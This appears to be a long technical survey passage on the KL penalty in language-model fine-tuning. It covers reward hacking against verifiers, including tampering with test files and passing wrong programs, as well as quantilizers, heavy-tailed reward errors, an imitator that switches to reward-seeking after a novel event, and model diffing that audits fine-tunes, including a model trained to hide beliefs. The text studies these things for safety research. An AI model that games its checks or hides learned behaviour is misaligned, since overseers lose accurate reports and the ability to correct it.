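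## Does staying close stop the model from exploiting flaws in its reward?

Some rewards have the same flaws however far the policy moves from the base model. For example, a test suite that checks a sorting program on ten lists accepts every wrong program that sorts those ten correctly. Collecting new human comparisons doesn't help, because there is no reward model to retrain. Staying close to the base model can make the policy less likely to write the wrong programs that the tests accept, but it doesn't fix the tests.

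*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies "accepted errors", its term for responses that pass the check but fail the intended task. An exploit is any method of producing such responses. Training reinforces exploits as well as correct work because the checker rewards both.

### How weak the penalty can be before an exploit takes over

Suppose that the base model does honest work almost every time and uses an exploit once in a million responses, and that the exploit earns 1 more than honest work. By the formula for the optimal policy, the exploit's odds against honest work after training are

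0.000001 · exp(1/β)

The exploit makes up half of the optimal policy's responses when β is 1/log(1,000,000), or about 0.07. Its share rises abruptly as β falls past this value, from 2% at β = 0.1 to 99.8% at β = 0.05.

A much rarer exploit lowers the threshold for β only a little, because the threshold depends on the logarithm of the exploit's probability under the base model. An exploit that appears in one in a trillion of the base model's responses still reaches even odds at β = 0.036. At β = 0.001, the exploit becomes more likely than not if its base probability is above about one in 10⁴³⁴, so the penalty prevents almost no exploit that earns a clearly higher reward.

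An exploit's rarity can still protect a model during training, independently of the penalty, because on-policy training reinforces only responses that the policy samples. If the policy produces an exploit at the base model's rate of one in a million, 100,000 responses have about a 10% chance of including it.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a case in which no tested penalty helped. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to score highly with a fixed language-model judge, with the penalty weight β set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1. When a stronger judge scored the results, all the policies showed similar reward hacking. The exploits may have had too large a reward advantage, or been too common under the base model, for penalties of this size to prevent them. A larger β might have stopped them, but it would probably have stopped much of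 the useful learning too.

### When the exploit earns the same as a correct answer

A test suite usually gives full marks to a wrong program that passes, just as it does to a correct one. At every β, the optimal policy keeps the base model's relative odds between any two equally rewarded responses, including these two programs. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) apply this to reward hacking and conclude that, on each prompt, the optimal policy's accepted answers are wrong exactly as often as the base model's.

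An exploit that is rare in the base model can become common after training, even though the ratio of exploits to correct solutions stays the same at every value of β. Suppose the base model solves a problem correctly 10% of the time, uses an exploit 0.1% of the time and otherwise fails. As β shrinks, the failures disappear and the exploit rises to about 1% of responses. On a harder problem that the base model solves once in 100,000 attempts, with the exploit still at 0.1%, the same training produces a policy that exploits the tests 99% of the time.

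The overall share of wrong answers among accepted ones can therefore rise even if the share on each problem stays constant. Before training, hard problems contribute few accepted answers. After training, they contribute as many as easy problems do, and more of theirs are wrong. In Li and colleagues' experiments, this effect alone would have raised the overall share by 5.7 percentage points, so reporting only the overall share can make it look as if training amplified an error rate that the model inherited from its base.

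The odds of an exploit against a correct answer change only if their rewards differ. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tests deducting a fixed amount of reward when a program detects that the model has tampered with the test files. Such a deduction has more effect when β is low. At β = 0.05, deducting 0.5 divides the exploit's odds against a correct answer by about 22,000 at the optimum. In the experiments, larger deductions cut Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate of reward hacking from 38% to 15% on one set of programming problems outside the training data, and from 14% to 3% on another. Tampering was easy to detect by comparing the files before and after, but that comparison can't identify a wrong program that happens to pass the tests.

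### How training changes the mix of right and wrong answers

Ordinary training doesn't follow the formula exactly. Each update raises the probability of responses that score above the average for their prompt and lowers that of responses below it. Because the same network handles every prompt, an update on one prompt also changes the probability of the same response to other prompts.

Consider one particular wrong answer that the checker accepts on some prompts and rejects on others. Let a be the policy's current pass rate. A prompt that accepts the answer pushes it up in proportion to 1 − a, and a prompt that rejects it pushes it down in proportion to a. If a share s of the policy's probability for this answer falls on the prompts that accept it, the net push is

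s·(1 − a) − (1 − s)·a = s − a

The wrong answer becomes more common if s is larger than the pass rate. The exact version weights each prompt by how strongly an update there carries over. Because the pass rate rises during training, the same wrong answer can become more common early on and less common later. Li and colleagues warn that other effects of sharing are about as large, so the formula suggests a direction of change but can't predict where a run will end.

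Researchers tested the idea on a network small enough that they could compute every probability exactly. A two-layer transformer with about 100,000 parameters learned the 64 products of two numbers from 2 to 9, answering with one of 100 two-digit strings. The checker always accepted the correct product and one wrong answer per problem, but the researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. The base model gave the correct product 44% of the time, and about 13% of its accepted answers were wrong.

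After training without a KL penalty, the share of accepted answers that were wrong fell to 2.5% when every problem had its own wrong answer, and accuracy reached 97%. When all 64 problems shared one wrong answer, the share averaged 16% and accuracy was 84%. The share ranged from 2% to 56% over ten of these runs, with a median slightly below the base model's share. At three times the learning rate, the share rose in all ten runs, by 60 points on average. It rose by 66 points with GRPO.

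To check that the shared network was responsible, the researchers gave each problem its own copy. The number of problems with the same wrong answer then made almost no difference. This is convincing for the small network, but the researchers had planted the wrong answers in its earlier training, and a larger model might have to discover an exploit itself.

A KL penalty pulled the policy back towards the base model's mix of answers, as the theory predicts, but this sometimes preserved errors that training would otherwise have removed. When every problem had its own wrong answer, raising β to 0.3 kept the share of wrong answers at the base model's level, and accuracy was 82%, compared with 98% without the penalty. The penalty helps against reward hacking only if the base model's mix is better than the one that training would otherwise reach.

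This may explain why studies of larger models disagree. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compares leaky test suites with hardened ones and, in Li and colleagues' summary, finds no growth in rewarded errors on individual tasks, which suggests that the model inherited them. *Countdown-Code* finds that reinforcement learning amplifies an exploit introduced by a trace of contamination in earlier training. Each wrong program in the leaky suites passes only the tests for its own task, whereas the *Countdown-Code* exploit, tampering with the tests, works on every task. Li and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis, since nobody has measured s in either setting. It also fits imperfectly, because their small network suppressed task-specific errors, while the study of leaky suites found that such errors held steady.

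The mechanism matters when time to repair a checker is limited. Li and colleagues started from a base model with both kinds of error and removed either the wrong answer that all problems shared or the same number of scattered ones. Removing the shared answer left true accuracy 8 points higher than removing scattered ones at the lower learning rate, and 38 points higher at the higher rate. The checker's scores did not show this difference, as they were at least 97% in every case.

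### What the checker's scores cannot reveal

Suppose a checker accepts two answers to a problem, but only one is correct. The rewards are the same whichever one it is, so a training rule that uses only the policy and the rewards must make the same update in both cases. If that update replaces the wrong answer with the right one in one case, it replaces the right answer with the wrong one in the other. Moya and colleagues use this to prove that no such rule can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct answers. The KL penalty is such a rule, and it limits the size of the change to the policy but not its direction.

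The result concerns guarantees that hold for every possible pattern of errors. A developer may have good reason to think that most of the base model's accepted answers are correct, in which case it is sensible to keep the base model's mix of those answers. But that judgement applies only to one base model on one set of problems, and the penalty provides no evidence for it.

Moya and colleagues also work out when the problem becomes self-reinforcing. Wrong answers that were accepted contribute to each update in proportion to their share of all accepted answers, so the push towards more of them strengthens as that share grows. A second effect can add to this push or oppose it, depending on whether the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers. They propose auditing some accepted responses for true correctness and using the results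 to adjust the updates. In their test on a language model, correctness fell while the reward rose, and the audits reversed the fall.

### Rewards with very large errors

A checker that gives only 0 or 1 caps the reward from an exploit at 1. When the reward has no upper limit, the risk depends on how often very large errors occur. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and defines the error as heavy-tailed if the probability of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x.

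The KL penalty is almost useless when the base model's reward scores have a heavy tail. For example, if the base model's responses score above t with probability 1/t³, a policy that raises the probability of scores above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1%, and otherwise behaves like the base model, gains at least 10 in average reward at a reverse KL of about 0.15 nats. A policy that instead raises the probability of scores above a million to one in 100,000 also gains at least 10, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. By favoring even higher scores, a policy can reach any average reward with an arbitrarily small divergence. If errors account for these enormous scores, the true reward hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

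With light-tailed errors, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain from error. If the errors are also independent of the true reward, the factor in the formula for the optimum splits in two:

exp( (true reward + error)/β ) = exp( true reward/β ) · exp( error/β )

The optimal policy's responses then have the same distribution of true reward as if the developer had trained on the true reward. A weaker penalty raises the average true reward, without limit if the true reward has no maximum. If the error has a heavy tail, this argument fails because the average of exp(error/β) is infinite and no optimal policy exists.

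To find out which case applies, the researchers examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts written by a chat model, the larger model's scores roughly followed a bell curve, which has light tails. Its scores on random tokens were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have moved the fine-tuned model 13 nats from its base model and raised the average reward by only about 0.026. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, but it found no sign of a heavy tail.

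Light tails alone do not make a reward safe. Over-optimisation still happens with learned reward models, probably because their errors depend on the true reward. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which responses of middling quality receive large random errors that average zero, and other responses receive none. The highest scores then go to middling responses, so strong optimisation gains nothing. They conclude that the KL penalty cannot by itself explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

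A developer can rule out the catastrophic case by clipping the reward, so that all scores above some level count the same. But clipping can introduce another flaw: for example, if a trading program's losses are clipped so that a ruinous loss counts the same as a moderate one, the program has no incentive to prefer the moderate one.

### Limiting every response instead of the average

Because KL divergence is an average, a policy can stay within a limit on it while making one very rare response far more common. A quantilizer prevents this by sorting the base model's responses by proxy reward and drawing at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the proposal.

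No response can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base model. If responses have hidden costs that the proxy reward misses, and no cost is below zero, it follows that

average cost under the quantilizer ≤ average cost under the base model / q

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a reverse KL of 2.3 nats from the base model. If the base model uses an exploit once in a million responses, the quantilizer uses it at most once in 100,000. A policy that only has to keep its reverse KL below 2.3 nats could use the same exploit in about 20% of its responses.

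Taylor also proved that no policy with the same worst-case guarantee earns more proxy reward than the quantilizer, if the developer knows only that the base model's hidden harm is acceptable on average. A commenter in *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this theorem the real contribution, since RLHF already had a term for staying close to the base model.

*When to use quantilization*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that objectives mixing reward with imitation tend to settle on a single action, whose hidden loss can be unlimited. This is too strong for the KL penalty, because its optimum is a spread of responses. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, that optimum never makes a response more than exp(1/β) times as likely as it was under the base model, so the KL penalty has a cap too. But matching quantilization's cap of 10 at q = 0.1 takes a β of 0.43, and at β = 0.05 the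 cap is 485 million. A trained policy that has collapsed onto a few responses may also exceed the optimum's cap. Best-of-n sampling provides a more dependable cap, because it can't make any response more than n times as likely.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that a quantilizer's guarantee depends on how the proxy reward can be wrong. The guarantee holds if the proxy can overrate an action by any amount but can underrate it only by a limited amount. If the proxy can be wrong without limit in both directions, only copying the base policy gives any guarantee. If it can overrate actions only by a limited amount, either pure copying or pure optimisation has a better guarantee than a quantilizer.

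Carey also tested approximate quantilizers on three simulated tasks, training networks to copy the highest-scoring of several hundred to several thousand human demonstrations. Reinforcement learning exploited flaws in the proxy reward in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better. Compared with a network that copied all the demonstrations, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 was clearly better at making a one-legged robot hop, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks, including the pinball game, the only one where the theory offered a guarantee.

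Quantilizers also give weaker protection on long tasks. If a quantilizer chooses each action separately with q = 0.1, a sequence of 20 actions can become 10²⁰ times as likely as under the base policy. MIRI's summary says that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to decisions over many steps and gives an efficient algorithm for problems with a finite number of states. Capping how much more likely an action can become does not prevent an exploit that the base model already uses often. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes conditioning a generative model as a natural way to build a quantilizer, but expresses doubt that this adds much safety.

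### Penalising where actions lead

Small changes to a policy's actions can add up to a very different outcome. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a program that doses insulin for simulated diabetic patients. Its proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. If a policy gives slightly less insulin at each step, its actions stay close to the base policy's, but its patients' glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range.

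They propose measuring the divergence between the states and actions that the two policies encounter over time. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and χ² the chi-squared divergence between these distributions. Measuring each reward in its own standard deviations under the base policy, they prove that

true gain ≥ ( proxy gain − √( (1 − r²)·χ² ) ) / r

With a correlation of 0.8 and a χ² of 1, the proxy reward must rise by more than 0.6 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any improvement in the true reward. With a χ² of 100, it must rise by more than 6 standard deviations. The bound often guarantees no improvement, but when its right-hand side is positive, the policy is better than the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can give such a guarantee in general.

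They compared penalties in four simulated environments. The divergence between the states the two policies visit has no simple formula, so they estimated it with a second network that learns to tell the two policies' experiences apart. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with each penalty at its best strength. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands.

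| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Glucose | Watering tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Base policy, no training | −2.3 | −12.3 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| KL on actions | −1.3 | −12.2 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.3 | −12.3 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.3 | −11.7 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.2 | −11.2 | −47.6 | 9.17 |

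Training without a penalty was disastrous in every task. Penalising actions prevented most of the harm, but in the pandemic and glucose tasks it did so by leaving the policy no better than the untrained one. Penalising states allowed real improvement, most of all for glucose. Choosing the best penalty strength requires knowing the true reward, but state penalties also did well over a wider range of strengths than action penalties.

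For a chatbot that writes a single response, the two approaches coincide, because the state is just the text so far, which the prompt and response fully determine. In a test of ordinary RLHF, the chi-squared penalty reached a true reward of 16.9 and the KL penalty 16.8, compared with 16.4 for the base model and 9.2 without a penalty. The distinction matters when a model uses tools or holds long conversations, because the tool outputs and user replies depend on more than the model's own words.

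Kwa and colleagues reply that a KL penalty on states has the same weakness to heavy-tailed errors as one on actions. The chi-squared version is less vulnerable to them. In the example where scores exceed t with probability 1/t³, moving from scores above 1,000 to scores above a million cuts the KL divergence from 0.15 to 0.0003 but raises χ² from about 100,000 to about 100 million.

### Staying close to an imitation of people

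All these limits depend on the base policy being safe to stay near. A language model imitates the people who wrote its training text. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that a capable agent can stay close to this imitation and still do things that none of those people would do.

Part of the problem is that KL divergence is asymmetric. Suppose a trusted person never takes some action and the imitation takes it 1% of the time. Training an imitator makes KL(person || imitation) small, here only 0.01 nats. But if a policy is identical to the imitation, KL(policy || person) is infinite even though KL(policy || imitation) is zero.

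Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that weights every computable explanation of a person's behaviour, giving shorter ones more weight. One explanation is that the person acts normally until some event that has never happened before, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. No past observation contradicts it. If describing the event and the switch in behaviour takes 100 extra bits, the imitator must give this explanation at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of its weight. A policy that follows it after the event therefore incurs a total KL penalty of at most about 69 nats, however many actions it takes. This bound doesn't depend on how the person would really have behaved.

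More training data helps very little. Data can rule out a switch after an event that has already occurred, but new situations keep arising, and the simplest situation that hasn't yet occurred becomes more complex extremely slowly as the data grows. Replacing KL with total variation would be worse, because under a limit on total variation, only actions that maximise the reward gain any probability, even if the base policy is the trusted person.

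The theorem describes an imitator that nobody can build, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real model. They trained an agent based on the language model Mixtral to play a teacher, while Mixtral itself wrote the student's lines. The agent was rewarded for how positive the student sounded. They limited the reverse KL over the whole 256-token conversation to 10 or 20 nats, and built the limit into the network so training could not override it.

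When allowed to diverge 20 nats from the base model, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, which the reward scored as neutral, and a neutral score was high enough to make silence a good strategy. The teacher used most of its 20 nats on the first few empty replies. After those, the base model gave further silence a high probability, so staying silent added almost nothing to the divergence. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the base model's teaching to this teacher's 89% of the time, and to the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time.

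Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers (the share corresponding to 10 nats) would answer a worried student with repeated silence. If they are right, the base model assigns too much probability to a simple pattern that people avoid, and reinforcement learning finds it. The theorem also requires that the highest-reward behaviour is usually simple, which the experiment doesn't show. The experiment also covers only a handful of training runs.

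It does show why the total divergence matters more than the divergence per token. With the same limit on total divergence, longer conversations had at least as large a proportion of empty replies, even though their average divergence per token was lower. An agent that writes 100,000 tokens with an average divergence of 0.001 nats per token has diverged by 100 nats in total, more than enough for the switch in the example above.

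Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the agent close to a more cautious imitator. This imitator keeps every explanation of the person's behaviour that is still reasonably plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one of these explanations is correct, no action gets a higher probability than the person would give it, so limiting divergence from the imitator also limits divergence from the person. Where the explanations disagree, the probabilities add up to less than one, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. Nobody has a practical way to compute such an imitator for a language model. Cohen and colleagues also accept that it could keep a system from finding good methods that people would never use.

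### When closeness keeps an exploit rare

The penalty works best when the base model often does honest work and hardly ever uses the exploit. Developers can check this before training by sampling from the base model. If 3,000 responses contain no exploit, its base probability is probably below one in 1,000. If the exploit earns 1 more unit of reward than honest work, a β of roughly 0.43 is then needed to keep it to about 1% of responses at the optimum. Finding no exploit in three million responses would lower the required β to 0.11, which is still far above the values that many developers use.

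A penalty this strong also suppresses correct solutions that the base model rarely finds, which removes much of the reason for training on hard programming problems. Even so, it doesn't change how likely a correct program is relative to a wrong one that passes the same tests. Better tests can change those odds, and so can auditing the programs that pass.

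## Does staying close make the changes from fine-tuning easier to read?

If a fine-tuned model stays close to its base, most of what a developer learned from months of testing the base model should still apply, so the developer can study only the changes instead of starting again after every round of fine-tuning. Fewer or smaller changes should also take less work to audit. Researchers discuss this reason for the penalty less than the other four. It concerns the difference between two models, so it is separate from the goal of keeping a model's written reasoning readable.

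### What the log-ratio records

The obvious tool for this kind of audit is the log-ratio, whose average over the policy's responses is the reverse KL. A response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so an auditor can break the divergence down by response and then by token.

At the optimum of the penalised objective, the log-ratio also gives the reward. Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging yields

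β · log( π*(y|x) / π0(y|x) ) = r(x,y) − β · log Z(x)

Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when comparing two responses. The identity lets DPO treat the left-hand side as a reward. In the three-response example at β = 1, the log-ratios of −0.52 for A, 0.48 for B and 2.48 for C differ by exactly as much as the rewards of 0, 1 and 3. Someone with only the two models and β could work out which responses the training favoured and by how much, but only within a single prompt, because a log-ratio of 2 may belong to the best response to one prompt and a mediocre response to another.

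Single tokens are harder to interpret. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that at the optimum

β · log-ratio of a token = reward for the token + V(after) − V(before)

V is the value of what the policy can still expect to earn from that point, net of the penalty. Suppose that response A begins with "No" and that B and C both begin with "Yes":

| Response | Log-ratio of first token | Log-ratio of the rest | Total |
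|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.52 | 0 | −0.52 |
| B | 0.67 | −0.19 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.67 | 1.81 | 2.48 |

"Yes" receives no reward by itself, but it has a positive log-ratio because the policy can still produce C after it. The rest of B has a negative log-ratio, even though B is better than A, because the policy could have continued to C instead.

The identity also fails away from the optimum, where many trained policies end up. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (2025) warns that a high token probability doesn't necessarily mean a high token reward when the policy is poorly trained. In *Se-DPO* (2026), the tokens with the largest log-ratios partway through DPO training overlapped only partly with those at the end. The log-ratio still measures exactly how the probabilities changed, even when those changes don't reflect what the reward favoured.

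### The same meaning in other words

A log-ratio applies to one exact string of tokens, but an auditor usually wants to know about a kind of behaviour. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) show how much the two can differ. They took prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement, wrote four responses that agree and four that disagree, and trained four small models with DPO's loss to favour agreement.

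On the eight original responses, the log-ratios ranked agreement above disagreement every time. On paraphrases of the same responses, they did so only about 2% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. An ordinary reward model trained on the same data ranked every paraphrase correctly. The log-ratios probably failed because raising the probability of one wording lowers the probability of the tokens competing for the same position, which often have similar meanings. An auditor therefore couldn't conclude from a higher log-ratio for one way of agreeing that the model had become more agreeable. They would need to sample the model's responses or check the log-ratios for many wordings.

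A high log-ratio also doesn't mean that the policy ever writes the response, because a response can become thousands of times as likely and still be too rare to appear. Razin and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Its log-ratios separated valid routes from invalid ones 99% of the time on new networks, yet the model never produced a valid route.

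### Small changes and sparse changes

The argument for readability assumes that smaller departures from the base model are also fewer, but the same KL penalty can result from a few large changes or many slight ones. Suppose a policy has diverged from its base model by 20 nats over a 1,000-token response. Every token may contribute 0.02 nats, which is enough to turn an even choice between two tokens into a 60:40 one. Or ten tokens may contribute 2 nats each, which is enough to raise a token's probability from 14% to 100%. An auditor can look at ten changes one at a time, but a thousand slight ones are much harder to make sense of.

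If anything, the penalty pushes training towards spreading changes out. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the shift in probability. Moving one 50:50 choice to 90:10 adds 0.37 nats to the divergence. Moving ten 50:50 choices to 54:46 shifts the same total probability but adds only 0.03 nats. If both bring the same reward, the ten slight changes score better on the penalised objective.

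Reinforcement learning seems to produce sparse changes even without a KL penalty. In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba (2026) compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two models trained from it with verifiable rewards. The team measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to KL divergence, between the base and trained models' next-token distributions at each token of the trained models' answers to competition mathematics problems. The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions after DAPO, a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty, and at more than 98% after SimpleRL, a more constrained recipe. SFT changed many more positions than DAPO did.

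The gap between the two recipes is weak evidence for the penalty's effect, because SimpleRL also limited each update more tightly and its model learned less, solving about 26% of the problems against 45% for the DAPO model. A cleaner comparison used a 7-billion-parameter model and changed only the upper limit on each update. With the tighter limit, fine-tuning changed fewer positions, but the largest changes were larger.

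The team then tested how much these few positions matter. They let the base model write the answers, but took the next token from the SimpleRL model wherever the two disagreed strongly. About 38 substitutions per answer, fewer than 4% of the tokens, raised accuracy from 8% to the SimpleRL model's level. Replacing about 29 of the SimpleRL model's tokens with the base model's choices removed the gain.

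An auditor could therefore find nearly everything that mattered by looking at a few dozen tokens per answer. Understanding why those tokens mattered would be harder, because the substitutions were mostly plausible and a human reader would often have considered the two models' choices interchangeable. The log-ratio shows where the models differ, but not why one wording leads to a correct answer more often.

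Larger changes can be easier to notice. At the positions with high divergence, more than 80% of the DAPO model's first choices were already among the base model's top three. But tokens that the base model gave a probability below 0.001 become first choices more than ten times as often under the method in *Rebellious Student* (2026) as under the methods compared with it. Raising such a token's probability to even 50% gives it a log-ratio above 6, which would stand out in any list of log-ratios.

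### Tests of reading what fine-tuning changed

Several groups have tried to work out what a model learned in fine-tuning by comparing it with its base, which is called model diffing. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested 33 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned for one narrow purpose. Most had learned a set of false facts, such as bad rules for baking cakes. Others had learned to give harmful advice, to hide a secret word or to prefer cats.

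The researchers ran each model and its base on 10,000 random web texts and compared their activations, the numbers passed between layers, in the middle of the network. They averaged the differences at each of the first five tokens and translated the averages into related words. They also added these differences to the fine-tuned model's activations while it wrote, which exaggerated the effects of fine-tuning. When asked for a joke about a barista, the cake model then started writing baking manuals.

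A GPT-5 agent that received these results and could ask both models five questions identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39%, even with 50 questions. The researchers attribute the clear trace to overfitting on training data that all concerned one subject. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace.

For ten of the models with false facts, the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with the original pretrained model instead of the chat model that the fine-tuning had started from. This made the overall difference much larger, because it now included all the chat training. The agent still did about as well as before, so the greater distance from the reference model did not hide the trace of the fine-tuning.

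The researchers also mixed ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data. With equal amounts of both, no agent's average grade exceeded 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying the broad subject. The models still learned the false facts, though less firmly in some cases. The added text probably also kept the models closer to their bases on ordinary text, although the researchers did not measure KL divergence. If so, staying close on ordinary text removed the evidence that an auditor would have used.

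*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) recovered some of this evidence from the output probabilities alone. The method takes the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web texts. At each position, it finds the 100 vocabulary tokens whose logits (the scores the model turns into probabilities) rose most in fine-tuning, then finds which tokens appear most often across positions. At any one position, the change in a token's logit equals its log-ratio plus a constant shared by all tokens, so this ranks tokens by log-ratio. The method found more relevant tokens than the activation method at every mixture of pretraining and fine-tuning text tested, up to a ratio of two to one, and gave the agent better results.

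A harder test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then trained to hide them. One pass over web text turned up tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. The token "chocolate", for example, matched a belief that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate.

Diff Mining probably works because it ignores how likely a token is. Suppose that fine-tuning raises the probability of "cake" from one in a million to one in 10,000 in an unrelated sentence. The log-ratio is 4.6, which puts "cake" near the top of the list. But the change adds less than 0.0005 nats to the KL divergence at that position, so the penalty may do almost nothing to prevent a change that an auditor can easily detect.

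Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, instead looked where the KL divergence was highest. They compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on ordinary user prompts. To find points where both models were confident but disagreed, they divided the divergence at each token by the models' combined uncertainty. They then sampled 20 short continuations per model from each of the highest-scoring points and asked another language model to describe the differences.

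Most of the differences were in formatting. For example, one version opened a formula with two dollar signs where the other used one, and one wrote headings where the other used bold text. This may partly reflect the models chosen, since other methods also found that the newer version used more tables and mathematical notation. But it also fits how KL divergence works, because each model gives its usual formatting a probability close to one. A change of convention therefore produces a large divergence, while a slight change in judgement may be spread over many words.

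*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that narrow fine-tuning makes small, sparse changes inside a model, which are hard to find. A crosscoder is a network that learns a dictionary of features for describing the activations of two models together, using only a few features at a time. Ordinary crosscoders use most of their features for what the models share, because a rare, small difference hardly affects their accuracy. The new version reserves most of its dictionary for differences and trains those features to predict how the two models' activations differ.

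The researchers tested the method on ten narrow fine-tunes of models with up to 9 billion parameters. In all ten, it found a feature linked to what the model had learned, and the researchers checked the link by strengthening or weakening the feature. Two earlier crosscoders succeeded on six and four of the ten. When the researchers compared two identical models, no feature stood out, so the method does not seem to produce false differences. Its success shows that small changes can be readable with the right tool, but the earlier crosscoders' failures are evidence against the idea that smaller changes are easier to find.

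None of these experiments varies the KL penalty or measures whether a smaller divergence makes a change easier to read. They show only that narrow training can leave a clear trace. A direct test would be to plant a known flaw in a reward, train copies of one model at several values of β until they reach the same score, and measure how often auditors find the flaw. The result is hard to predict. A stronger penalty may leave fewer unrelated changes to search through, but it may also make the flawed behaviour rarer, and an exploit that appears in 1% of responses is harder to find than one that appears in half.

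### What a small average can hide

The main objection to this reason is that KL divergence is an average over prompts. Suppose fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour by 20 nats on one prompt in 100,000 and not at all on the rest. On that prompt, a typical response from the fine-tuned model is about 485 million times as likely as it was under the base model, but the change adds only 0.0002 nats to the average. No developer would notice that in a training log, and an auditor who tried 1,000 random prompts would have about a 1% chance of including the changed prompt.

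The penalty itself applies to each prompt in training, so at β = 0.05 a change of 20 nats on one prompt reduces the reward there by a full unit, however rare the prompt. But it doesn't apply to prompts that never appear in training, as the work on forgetting showed. In either case, the average alone can't show that the change is harmless.

Kempf and colleagues met a milder version of this problem with a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume that its user is a woman. The assumption showed up when they asked what to wear to a wedding, but neither of their two main methods found it in responses to 1,000 ordinary prompts. Only 57 of those prompts were likely to bring it out, and even on these the model made the assumption in fewer than 7% of responses, no more often than its base model. Diff Mining has a similar limit. It found a hidden belief about colour words in Spanish responses only when Kocher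 and colleagues used Spanish or multilingual text, and one about writing probabilities as odds when they used mathematics problems.

The size of the average is also a poor guide to how much a change matters. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, estimated typical divergences between publicly available models from the probabilities that they gave to 10,000 fixed texts:

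| Models compared | Median KL divergence (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| Before and after 8-bit quantisation | 0.44 |
| Before and after 4-bit quantisation | 0.49 |
| Random pairs of the same model type | 0.95 |
| Random pairs of any type | 2.2 |

Quantisation stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. It isn't meant to teach the model anything, yet it moved the typical model slightly further than fine-tuning did. The fine-tuning figure is about 270 nats over a text of average length. This isn't directly comparable with the 6 or 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed, because they measured divergence on the policy's own short continuations.

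### When a small difference helps an auditor

How much staying close to the base model helps people read the changes from fine-tuning depends on how well they understand the base model. Kassem and colleagues found that strengthening one feature made some base models give harmful advice that they normally would not. Fine-tuning had activated something already in the base model. A slight change can do this, and months of testing the base model may not have revealed the resulting behavior.

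This reason is most convincing when the base model has been in use for a long time, the fine-tuning has one narrow purpose, and the auditor can compare the two models on prompts where a failure would do harm. A few large differences are easier to audit than many slight ones, but the ordinary penalty doesn't favour them. A developer who wants an auditable model should keep the exact base model and the fine-tuning data, and record both the average divergence and the prompts where divergence is largest. Those records are useful whether or not the training included a penalty.

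## Which model should training stay close to, and is a fixed reference still needed?

The reference model in the KL penalty can be the base model or any other model with the same vocabulary, including one that changes during training. The five reasons for staying close favour different reference models, and the need for stable training also affects the choice.

| Reference model | What closeness to it preserves | Main reason to choose it |
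|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | Resemblance to human-written text | It holds knowledge that the reward lacks |
| SFT model | The habits taught by demonstrations | It is a prior nearer to what developers want |
| Model whose responses trained the reward model | Overlap with the responses people compared | The reward model is most accurate there |
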